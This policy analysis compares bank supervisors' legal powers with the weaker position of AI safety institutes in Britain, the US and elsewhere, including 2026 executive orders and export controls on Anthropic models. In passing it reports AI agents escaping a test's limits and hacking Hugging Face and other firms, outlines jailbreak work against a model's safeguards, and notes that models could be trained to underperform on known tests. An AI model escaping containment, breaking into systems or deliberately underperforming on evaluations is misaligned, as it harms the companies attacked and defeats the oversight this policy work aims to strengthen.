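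He doubts that they can do this reliably. He accepts that the research as a whole shows that supervision contributes to safety, but three of the country's 30 largest banks failed within weeks of one another in 2023 despite mostly complying with the rules. The work has also become harder. The combined assets of the five largest bank holding companies grew from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, and their business is now far more complicated. Senior officials find it hard to monitor examiners' judgements, so they impose standard procedures, which can discourage examiners from using judgement at all. He concludes that supervision may be unfit for its purpose even under leaders who believe in it, and suggests that using AI may be the best hope of improving it.

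### The case for less discretion

Banks draw a different lesson from SVB. Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, argued in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners had neither ranked their findings nor focused them on the financial risks that destroyed the bank. He called the ratings highly subjective and said that SVB's often bore no relationship to its actual risk. He also pointed out that supervisors had failed to enforce existing standards.

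Banks also object on legal grounds. Under American administrative law, an agency must normally publish a proposal and consider comments before it makes a binding rule. Industry representatives say supervisors avoid this process when they press banks to follow expectations that no rule contains. Tarullo agrees that supervisors should not raise capital requirements indirectly or dictate how a bank organises its management.

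US policy has since become more favorable to banks. In October 2025, the OCC and the FDIC proposed to define an "unsafe or unsound practice" mainly by actual or likely material financial harm. The following month, the Fed told its examiners to prioritize material financial risks over procedures and documentation. It also plans to cut its supervision staff by 30%, according to press reports that Tarullo cites. He calls the approach of President Trump's appointees light-touch and warns that growing presidential control over the agencies could make political pressure on supervisors a formal part of how they work.

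The list of SVB's open findings supports Newell's complaint about priorities. It had 13 findings about computers and data and one about interest rates, so an examiner reading it would not guess what was about to sink the bank. Better priorities would have helped, but a stricter test of financial harm probably would not have, and it could have slowed supervisors further. In early 2022, SVB's reported profits and capital looked healthy, and the best warnings concerned its board, its risk managers and its auditors. Supervisors already believed they lacked enough evidence to act on those weaknesses.

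### Powers, skill, will and independence

Legal powers are not enough. The Dallas office kept its authority when it lost its staff, but the thrifts still took more risk. The SEC's staff lacked the skill to test Madoff's story, while SVB's supervisors understood several of the bank's weaknesses but lacked the will to make it fix them. Supervisors also need independence, because even a skilled and willing examiner can have superiors who fear Congress or the White House. A legislature can grant powers in one statute, but staff, skill, will and independence take years to build and can disappear without any change in the law.

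The evidence that powers are necessary is thinner, because these studies do not compare supervisors who have powers with supervisors who lack them. One British example is the Bank of England, which supervised banks largely by persuasion until 1979. In the 1920s its governor, Montagu Norman, thought that Barclays and Lloyds were taking dangerous risks by buying banks overseas, but according to Woods, Norman had no power to make them sell. He denied the overseas businesses access to the Bank's facilities, with little immediate effect. Parliament gave the Bank a formal supervisory role in 1979, after a series of failures in a decade when as few as six people may have worked directly on bank supervision. In 1991, the Bank had to shut the British operations of BCCI, an international bank that had hidden an enormous fraud for years.

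## What can an AI safety institute make a developer do?

As of December 2026, neither the British nor the American institute has any of a bank supervisor's five legal powers. Each can ask a frontier developer for a model, test what it receives, suggest changes and tell its government what it found. A developer can refuse without breaking the law. The institutes in Japan, Singapore, Canada, Australia and South Korea have no more power over developers, although a South Korean minister has some.

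### How the British institute gets a model

Ministers created UK AISI by administrative decision in 2023, as a unit inside a government department. Parliament passed no act to set it up. Its staff can do roughly what other civil servants without special powers can do, which includes research, publishing and signing agreements with willing companies. Against the checklist, the position is as follows:

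- Licensing: a company needs no permission from the institute, or from anyone else, to train a frontier model in Britain or to sell access to one.
- Compelled information: the institute cannot demand test results, safety plans or reports of incidents.
- Examination: its staff see a developer's systems by invitation.
- Corrective direction: it can recommend a fix, and the developer decides whether to make it.
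- Sanction: it cannot fine anyone or ban a product.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, similarly told Parliament in April 2026 that the institute builds up evidence about risks and works with companies to "suggest mitigations" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). By then it had tested more than 30 models, and Narayan said its findings had led developers to change models before release.

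When asked whether to require independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan replied that the government wants to regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. Under that approach, the FCA deals with a bank that uses AI badly, and a medical regulator deals with an unsafe diagnostic product. It suits those cases, but a developer can run a powerful model internally for months before any customer uses it, and during that time no British regulator has a "use" to regulate.

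The regulators' coverage is also uneven. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators handle some AI harms but no single body co-ordinates the regulators. The committee also thought that developers had far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems.

The institute's access to unreleased models therefore depends on agreements. A memorandum that the government signed with OpenAI in July 2025, for example, provided for more sharing of technical information with the institute but was not legally binding. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had still not let the institute test a model before release. Later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

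In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold models from the British testers. Kelly (2026) reported at the time, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model. Anthropic faced no legal consequence in Britain.

The institute is at least well funded for a body of its kind. In a statement that October, Narayan said it had more than 100 technical specialists. Its budget is £80 million a year, which Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, compared with worldwide AI spending of over £2 trillion, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The autumn Budget added £500 million, but that money also pays for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The PRA and the FCA, by contrast, charge fees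 to the firms they authorise, so their income does not depend on each Budget.

### The law that did not arrive

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the government's legislative plans, repeated the aim but listed no AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would legislate the following year. He wanted to make the companies' voluntary commitments on testing legally binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, outside ministers' day-to-day control.

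These two changes need not go together. Binding commitments would have given some authority the means to enforce testing. Arm's-length status alone would have made the institute more independent of ministers, but developers could still have refused testing.

According to press reports in early 2025, ministers postponed the bill partly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. By that summer Kyle preferred a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant a delay of at least another year. In a debate on 8 January 2026, a peer complained that the government had promised regulation in that parliamentary session and then stalled (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer also complained that companies had to prepare for possibly heavy-handed rules without knowing what the rules would be. The session ended without a bill, and the government's work on compulsory testing lapsed during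 2026.

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

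Five weeks later Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that Britain could not rely solely on developers to assess their own risks. He announced a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents and said he would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, could better protect essential services. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October the government tabled a clause for that bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms, but the clause was not yet law.

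### What happened when the institute's department disappeared

UK AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government abolished in 2026. Narayan was a minister there in April, but by September Onwurah was addressing her letter to him at the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. At the end of November, the institute's web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still described the institute as a research organisation within the old department.

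The institute had no legal powers to lose in the move. Its testing agreements continued and its directors gained direct access to the prime minister, so the move seems to have done little practical damage. But ministers could have closed the institute as easily as they moved it.

Financial regulators have more legal protection than AI safety institutes. When the UK government wanted to break up the Financial Services Authority, it had to ask Parliament to amend the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, and MPs debated how to divide the authority's functions. The amended act gave its successors, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, powers and duties that applied whichever party was in office. No comparable act obliges a minister to keep AI testers, publish their findings or protect their director from dismissal.

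### The Committee's ten gaps

The fullest official account of what the institute cannot do comes from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has members from three parties. It opened its inquiry on 13 October 2026 with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind answered them the same day, and the institute appeared after that, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November.

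Its ten gaps overlap heavily with the powers that bank supervisors already hold. The table lists them beside the closest power on the checklist.

| Gap in the British framework | Closest supervisory power |
|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | None: this is a matter of standards |
| No statutory power to obtain models | Compelled information and examination |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Examination |
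| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company | Corrective direction |
| No duty to produce safety evidence before release | Compelled information, or licensing if release needs approval |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Compelled information |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Corrective direction |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Licensing |
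| Inadequate liability and redress | None: mainly a matter for the courts |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | None, although whistleblowers give supervisors information |

The list has no separate entry for penalties, which a duty to hand over a model would also need.

#### Access to models

To give an AI safety institute the power to obtain models, Parliament would have to decide whether a developer must hand over the model's files or only let testers send it questions, how long before release the tests must start, and whether a small update counts as a new model. Otherwise, a developer could comply with the law by lending an early version for a few days.

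Geography is a harder problem. The committee notes that firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British statute could set conditions for selling a model in Britain and bind a developer's British subsidiary. It would give Britain more power over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. But a British court cannot send officers into an office in San Francisco to collect a model that its developer has decided not to sell in Britain.

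#### Independent verification

Suppose a developer states that its safeguards block nearly all requests for help with a biological weapon. An institute with access to the model can test this claim by trying to get past the safeguards. If the developer also states that no employee can switch the safeguards off, testing the model is not enough. Someone has to inspect access records, question engineers and perhaps watch the system in use, as a bank examiner does during a visit.

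At a hearing on 30 November 2026, Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's publication. Burnham wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks, and suggested that they could work inside the companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Examiners have worked inside large banks for years. But an expert who works inside a company only with its permission may have to leave if the company withdraws that permission.

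#### The power to stop a release

If the institute finds a serious weakness three days before a launch and the developer considers it minor, the institute can argue its case and warn ministers, and a minister can call the chief executive. If the developer still disagrees, it can launch on schedule.

A power to halt a release would also be useless once a model's weights have been published. Developers in China, in particular, publish increasingly capable open-weight models, and a halt after publication would leave thousands of copies in circulation. The committee therefore treats irreversible release as a separate gap. Only a control that applies before publication would be effective.

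The committee does not say that new powers alone would be enough. It suggests that Britain may need five approaches together:

- targeted legislation against known risks
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights
- criminal penalties for misusing models
- an international convention on AI safety

It also says that government, which is accountable to Parliament, must make the final decisions about which risks society should accept. On that view, UK AISI could remain a research body that supplies technical findings, and a minister or regulator would have the power to act on them.

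### The government's answer so far

By convention, the government has two months to reply to a select committee, so its formal response to *Guardrails for growth* is due in January 2027. Burnham told the 30 November hearing that he would seek international agreement on four principles: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that he has asked AI companies to be transparent and is offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027.

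Burnham also published the letter that the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had sent him the day before. They warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they called this outcome highly uncertain. Without legal powers, the institute could still warn the head of government, who changed his public position within a day or so, but its letter did not oblige any developer to do anything.

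On 5 December, Metreweli called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models, including open-weight ones, before release. She compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine. The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the clearest rejection of a new law, telling the BBC that a legal step would be "counterproductive" if it meant Britain lost access to frontier models. In remarks quoted in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026), he said no country could legislate for this alone because the best models come first from the United States and later from China.

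Reynolds has a point about British customers. Many British organisations rent their AI through subscriptions and cloud services, as Business Quarter notes, and a developer might delay a product in Britain to avoid an extra test. The risk probably depends on the test, because a two-week examination that runs alongside an American one would burden a developer much less than a separate British approval process with no deadline.

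Reynolds's argument is weaker as a defence of the institute's current arrangements. The institute lost its early access in September without any new British law, so keeping testing voluntary does not secure that access either. According to Faisal, Reynolds was responding to calls for a law to slow AI down, whereas Business Quarter presents his answer as a rejection of compulsory testing. A government could require tests without limiting the pace of development. Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections before the international talks finish.

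Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should prepare to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help British testing companies become trusted providers, with the national accreditation service certifying those that meet its requirements. That would increase the supply of outside experts that a British version of the skilled-person report would need. It would also go beyond the institute's present remit, so ministers would have to widen it.

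### The American centre inside a standards agency

CAISI's legal position is just as weak. The Commerce Department announced the original institute in 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) without a vote in Congress. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute survived because the department had created it and could keep it.

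NIST describes itself as a non-regulatory agency. Congress founded its predecessor in 1901 to maintain standards of measurement. Businesses use most NIST standards because they find them useful or because another authority requires them. Congress has also given NIST work on AI, including a 2020 instruction to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. A centre inside NIST can do research, publish guidance and make agreements with companies, but it gets no authority from NIST to inspect them.

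The American agreements work much like the British ones. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum that gave the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Each company also agreed to research with the institute how to test models and reduce their risks. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in 2025, he told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as hacking and biological weapons. He presented it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

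In 2025 CAISI evaluated several models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, without an agreement by running the published files on its own computers. NIST cannot penalize a company that refuses to share an unreleased model. Other parts of the US government have stronger tools, including export controls, which a separate Commerce Department bureau administers.

For a short time, the department could compel developers to hand over information. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence, to require companies to report their plans to train the very largest models and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the export-control bureau proposed making these reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order. Officials would have learned from the reports what developers believed about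 their own models, but the order did not give the testers at NIST a right to check whether those beliefs were correct.

Money is another constraint. The American institute's initial $10 million, roughly a tenth of UK AISI's present annual budget, came from Congress's spending deal for 2024. A spending deal lets an agency pay for something that year, but it does not create a permanent body or give that body powers over anyone, and the next Congress can drop the funding.

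### What the bills in Congress would change

Lawmakers have proposed several bills to establish the centre by statute. Senators from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in April 2024, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it that July. It would have established the institute at NIST and directed it to develop voluntary standards and guidelines and help companies and agencies assess AI systems. In September, the House science committee approved a comparable bill that would have given NIST a centre for AI "advancement and reliability". Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. More recent proposals to establish CAISI by statute include H.R. 9363 and a draft called the Great American AI Act.

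Whether such a bill grants powers depends on the duties it places on companies. A clause that requires the centre's director to evaluate advanced models binds only the director, so a developer can still refuse. The director can then report to Congress that the evaluation did not take place. Compulsory access needs a clause that requires developers to submit their models, another that sets the consequences if they don't, and usually a route to a court. The 2024 Senate bill was built around voluntary work and did not require developers to submit models.

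The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in a federal testing programme and supply information on request. They could not deploy a system until they had complied, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. But the bill would give the programme to the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, rather than to CAISI.

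A statute would help CAISI even if it gave the centre no powers. A commerce secretary could no longer abolish the centre with an announcement, and Congress could authorise several years of funding. Staff might find it easier to resist pressure over a particular result if the law set out their duties. Developers would gain a more predictable partner, but would be as free as they are now to refuse to work with it.

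### Five smaller institutes

The Japanese government placed its institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already worked on computer security. The institute, in which several ministries take part, writes guides to evaluation and works with foreign counterparts. Under an AI law Japan passed in 2025, businesses are expected to co-operate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful cases and give advice, but the law contains no fines. A developer that refuses to co-operate with the institute risks official disapproval, which may matter more in Japan than elsewhere.

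Singapore's institute is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. Its researchers study how to test models and make them safer, and have no more authority to inspect a company than other university staff. In November 2025, Australia announced an institute within its industry department, with about A$30 million in funding. It advises existing regulators, which can use their own powers under consumer, privacy or other laws. Shortly afterwards, the government's national AI plan set aside an earlier proposal for mandatory safety rules.

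Canada launched its institute by ministerial decision in November 2024, while Parliament was considering a bill with much stronger powers than the institute's. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister demand records, order an audit and stop the use of a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill died when the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025. The institute continued to fund and do research because its existence did not depend on the bill.

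South Korea's law goes furthest. The country's institute is part of a state-funded electronics research centre, and the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, expressly allows the science minister to run such a body. The act also requires developers of very large models to assess their risks and report the results to the minister, who can investigate suspected breaches and order a company to correct them. A company that defies an order can be fined up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The institute can provide expertise for an investigation, but the minister decides whether to open one.

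## Did the turn to security in 2025 bring the institutes more authority?

The British and American institutes both changed their names and missions in 2025, but neither gained any legal powers in the process. In 2026 the US government began restricting frontier models on security grounds, and those restrictions show how much a security mission adds to an institute's influence over what developers release.

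### The two renamings

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The government emphasised serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although its founding paper had listed bias among the effects on society that the institute planned to test.

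Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and he was largely right. Its staff kept testing models before release and studying how people might lose control of them. Loss of control is still on the government's agenda in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

The American change went further. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained in June 2025 that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". His department told the renamed centre, CAISI, to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also told CAISI to examine foreign AI systems for hidden access points and covert foreign influence, which led to CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models. CAISI must also resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology, a duty that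 fits awkwardly with its job of testing American companies' products.

The old institute had already lost some of its subject matter. Wired reported in March 2025 that new instructions to its outside research partners left out AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and included work on reducing "ideological bias". But the voluntary agreements with developers and the testing continued. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuation of the core mission and added that lawmakers still had to give the centre enough resources and authority.

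### Narrower, or closer to power?

The new names can be read as narrowing the institutes' work, since security covers less than safety. In 2025, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that removing bias from the security institute's scope could leave many harms to people and society unaddressed. For example, a model that marks down job applicants because of their names may break equality law once an employer uses it. But a security institute has little reason to look for that fault before release, because it doesn't help terrorists or hackers.

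On the other reading, a security mission brings testers closer to secret knowledge and to agencies with real power. Testers need to know which step in making a weapon is the hard one to judge whether a model's answer matters, and intelligence and defence agencies are the most likely to know. Ministers may also listen sooner to a warning about cyber-attacks than to one about unfairness.

Evidence from Britain gives some support to this second reading. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, UK AISI has more influence across government than CAISI does. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

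These connections give the institute knowledge and a chance to be heard, but no power over developers. The National Cyber Security Centre also mostly advises organisations. In October 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, told developers he would legislate where necessary, but at the time he could only urge them not to release systems whose risks they could not control.

### The June order on early access

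In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told several agencies to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The process has four parts:

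1. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and water.

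The 30 days therefore fall before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Under Section 3(c), this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security, a law and policy publication, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created such a regime anyway without a supporting statute, and the order invokes none. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* nevertheless treats the government benchmark as groundwork for a mandatory regime, because any such regime would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous.

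The order did little for CAISI and does not name it. It requires the agencies in charge to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that some officials wanted the traditional national security agencies to keep handling the security side of AI. Lutnick had also limited CAISI to leading unclassified evaluations, so it had a weak case for running a classified test. Once AI testing became a matter of national security, older and better-connected agencies had a stronger claim to it.

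The order is also narrower than CAISI's mission. The order's benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon could fall below the threshold.

In her proposal for the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. She suggests bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Bank supervisors also write and apply standards, but banks can read most of them and challenge a decision in court.

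### Eighteen days of export controls

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger tool. On 12 June, it sent Anthropic a letter telling the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, which CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) describes as a restricted version of Mythos. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

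The dispute concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

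Three days before the letter, Xander Davies of UK AISI wrote that his team had made "substantial progress" towards one. The team got harmful answers to single questions within hours of gaining access, and after two more days of work it sometimes got several harmful steps in a row. But a jailbreak described by Amazon, rather than the British finding, apparently prompted the letter. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that this jailbreak had alarmed the Commerce Department. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

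Washington and Anthropic gave very different accounts of the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, described a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said this had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Neither account is independent, and outsiders had little technical evidence to help them choose between the two.

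The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is strange here because the government had disclaimed any approval system four weeks earlier.

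### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 without receiving any such letter. On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the delay "bad news". According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, OpenAI accepted the delay as the best way to reach a wider release but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

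OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department stop a competitor's product in an afternoon, and it complied with the request much as banks do in the informal early stages of supervision. But a bank can look up the law its supervisor would use if the bank refused. OpenAI had no published rule to consult and no formal decision to appeal.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the start of August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that an official confirmed the framework was finished but gave no details of how the government would measure or report results. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and the executive order did not require it to.

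Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), companies can submit closed models, whose files they keep private, and the framework does not restrict open models after release. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework's text under the freedom-of-information law on 7 August and later sued. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. One was a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The group had also asked for records that identified the framework's legal authority.

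There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and the tests may reveal what the NSA knows. Those reasons don't obviously justify secrecy about who may take part, how long a review lasts or how a company can object. Banking agencies, for instance, publish the procedures their examiners follow.

### What CAISI did

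CAISI was mostly an adviser in the Fable episode. It seems to have tested the model days before the withdrawal, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. After the letter, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials. Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. The important dispute was among people close to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

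The power that stopped Fable belonged to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, which was in the same department as CAISI even before the institute was renamed. The case was close to an ideal test of the second reading of the turn to security, because the institute had examined the model, the subject was hacking, and an agency in the same department had legal power. The institute's findings still did not drive the decision.

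CAISI's position weakened during the year. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. CAISI had about $15 million for the year. UK AISI has nearly six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff.

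Transformer also notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's two models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is limited evidence, because CAISI may have reported vulnerabilities that nobody made public. CAISI may also regain some influence. Reports during the summer described its part in the voluntary standards as "crucial", and bills in Congress would give it a statutory basis.

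### The letter compared with a supervisor's order

An American banking agency can also act against a firm overnight. The Commerce Department's letter differs from such action mainly in what the firm can know and challenge.

| | Cease-and-desist order against a US bank | Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute written for supervising banks | Export-control law, which had never before restricted access to an AI model |
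| Published standard | "Unsafe or unsound" practice, a broad phrase with a long history in the courts | No published threshold for an unsafe model |
| Reasons given | A notice that sets out the alleged facts | No specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic |
| Right of appeal | A hearing first, then a federal court; for an emergency order, ten days to ask a court to suspend it | No hearing first, and little ordinary court review under export law |
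| Duration | Until the agency ends it, often on written conditions | 18 days, until the department sent a second letter |

The legal basis is the most disputed point. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the letter fits poorly with the rule it cited. That rule concerns military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military uses the models enabled.

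It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can be a "deemed export", but only if someone releases the technology. A person who types a question into Fable receives an answer and never sees the model's files. The department might reply that a foreign company can ask a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. The essay counters that the deemed-export rules exclude compiled software, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the original code from it.

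Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He calls its authority plausible because some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build hacking tools. He still doubts that remote use is an export, because the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring such use under the controls, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, but the department withdrew the directive a week later.

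The department compares well on duration, since Wells Fargo was under its asset cap for more than seven years and Anthropic lost its two models for less than three weeks. But Wells Fargo had a published order listing the plans and outside reviews it had to complete, while Anthropic had Sacks's public statement, quoted by InfoQ (2026), that the administration hoped it would fix the safety issue. Anthropic's rescue also owed a good deal to senior officials who wanted the matter settled, and a smaller developer might not have found such allies.

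### Is this licensing?

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Conner, who works at a left-leaning think tank, makes the case at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together the steps let the administration decide what standards a new model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. He also argues that, after what happened to Anthropic, a developer cannot treat a request as optional.

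Conner's main worry is favouritism. An administration that chooses trusted partners in secret could give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other, or delay one company's release while its competitor goes ahead. The concern has some basis, since the Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic for months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Conner also concedes that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

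Critics on the right reached a similar conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, described the order as an involuntary preapproval regime. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute complained to Fortune (2026) of licensing "behind closed doors".

The administration says the framework is voluntary. Section 3(c) supports that position, and no law requires a developer to submit a model or wait for an answer. According to Sacks, the export control was a reluctant last resort against one company that would not fix a dangerous fault. Anthropic also did not need a permit to release Fable initially.

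Both descriptions fit part of the evidence. The framework and the request to OpenAI did not exercise statutory power, because a refusal would have broken no law. The letter to Anthropic did claim statutory power, and it changed the possible consequences of a refusal. "De facto licensing" is a fair name for what happened in June and early July, when two leading developers waited for official approval before offering a model widely. It is less certain that the term describes a lasting system, since the evidence is two cases and a framework that outsiders cannot read.

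A real licence would also give developers two things that banks have and they now lack: a rough idea of what they must do to keep their permission, and a way to contest losing it. Anthropic asked for much the same in its statement of 12 June, which said government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process. The present arrangement depends on a theory of export-control law that a court may yet reject. If a court did reject it, officials could still ask developers to delay a release, but they would have lost their most convincing threat.

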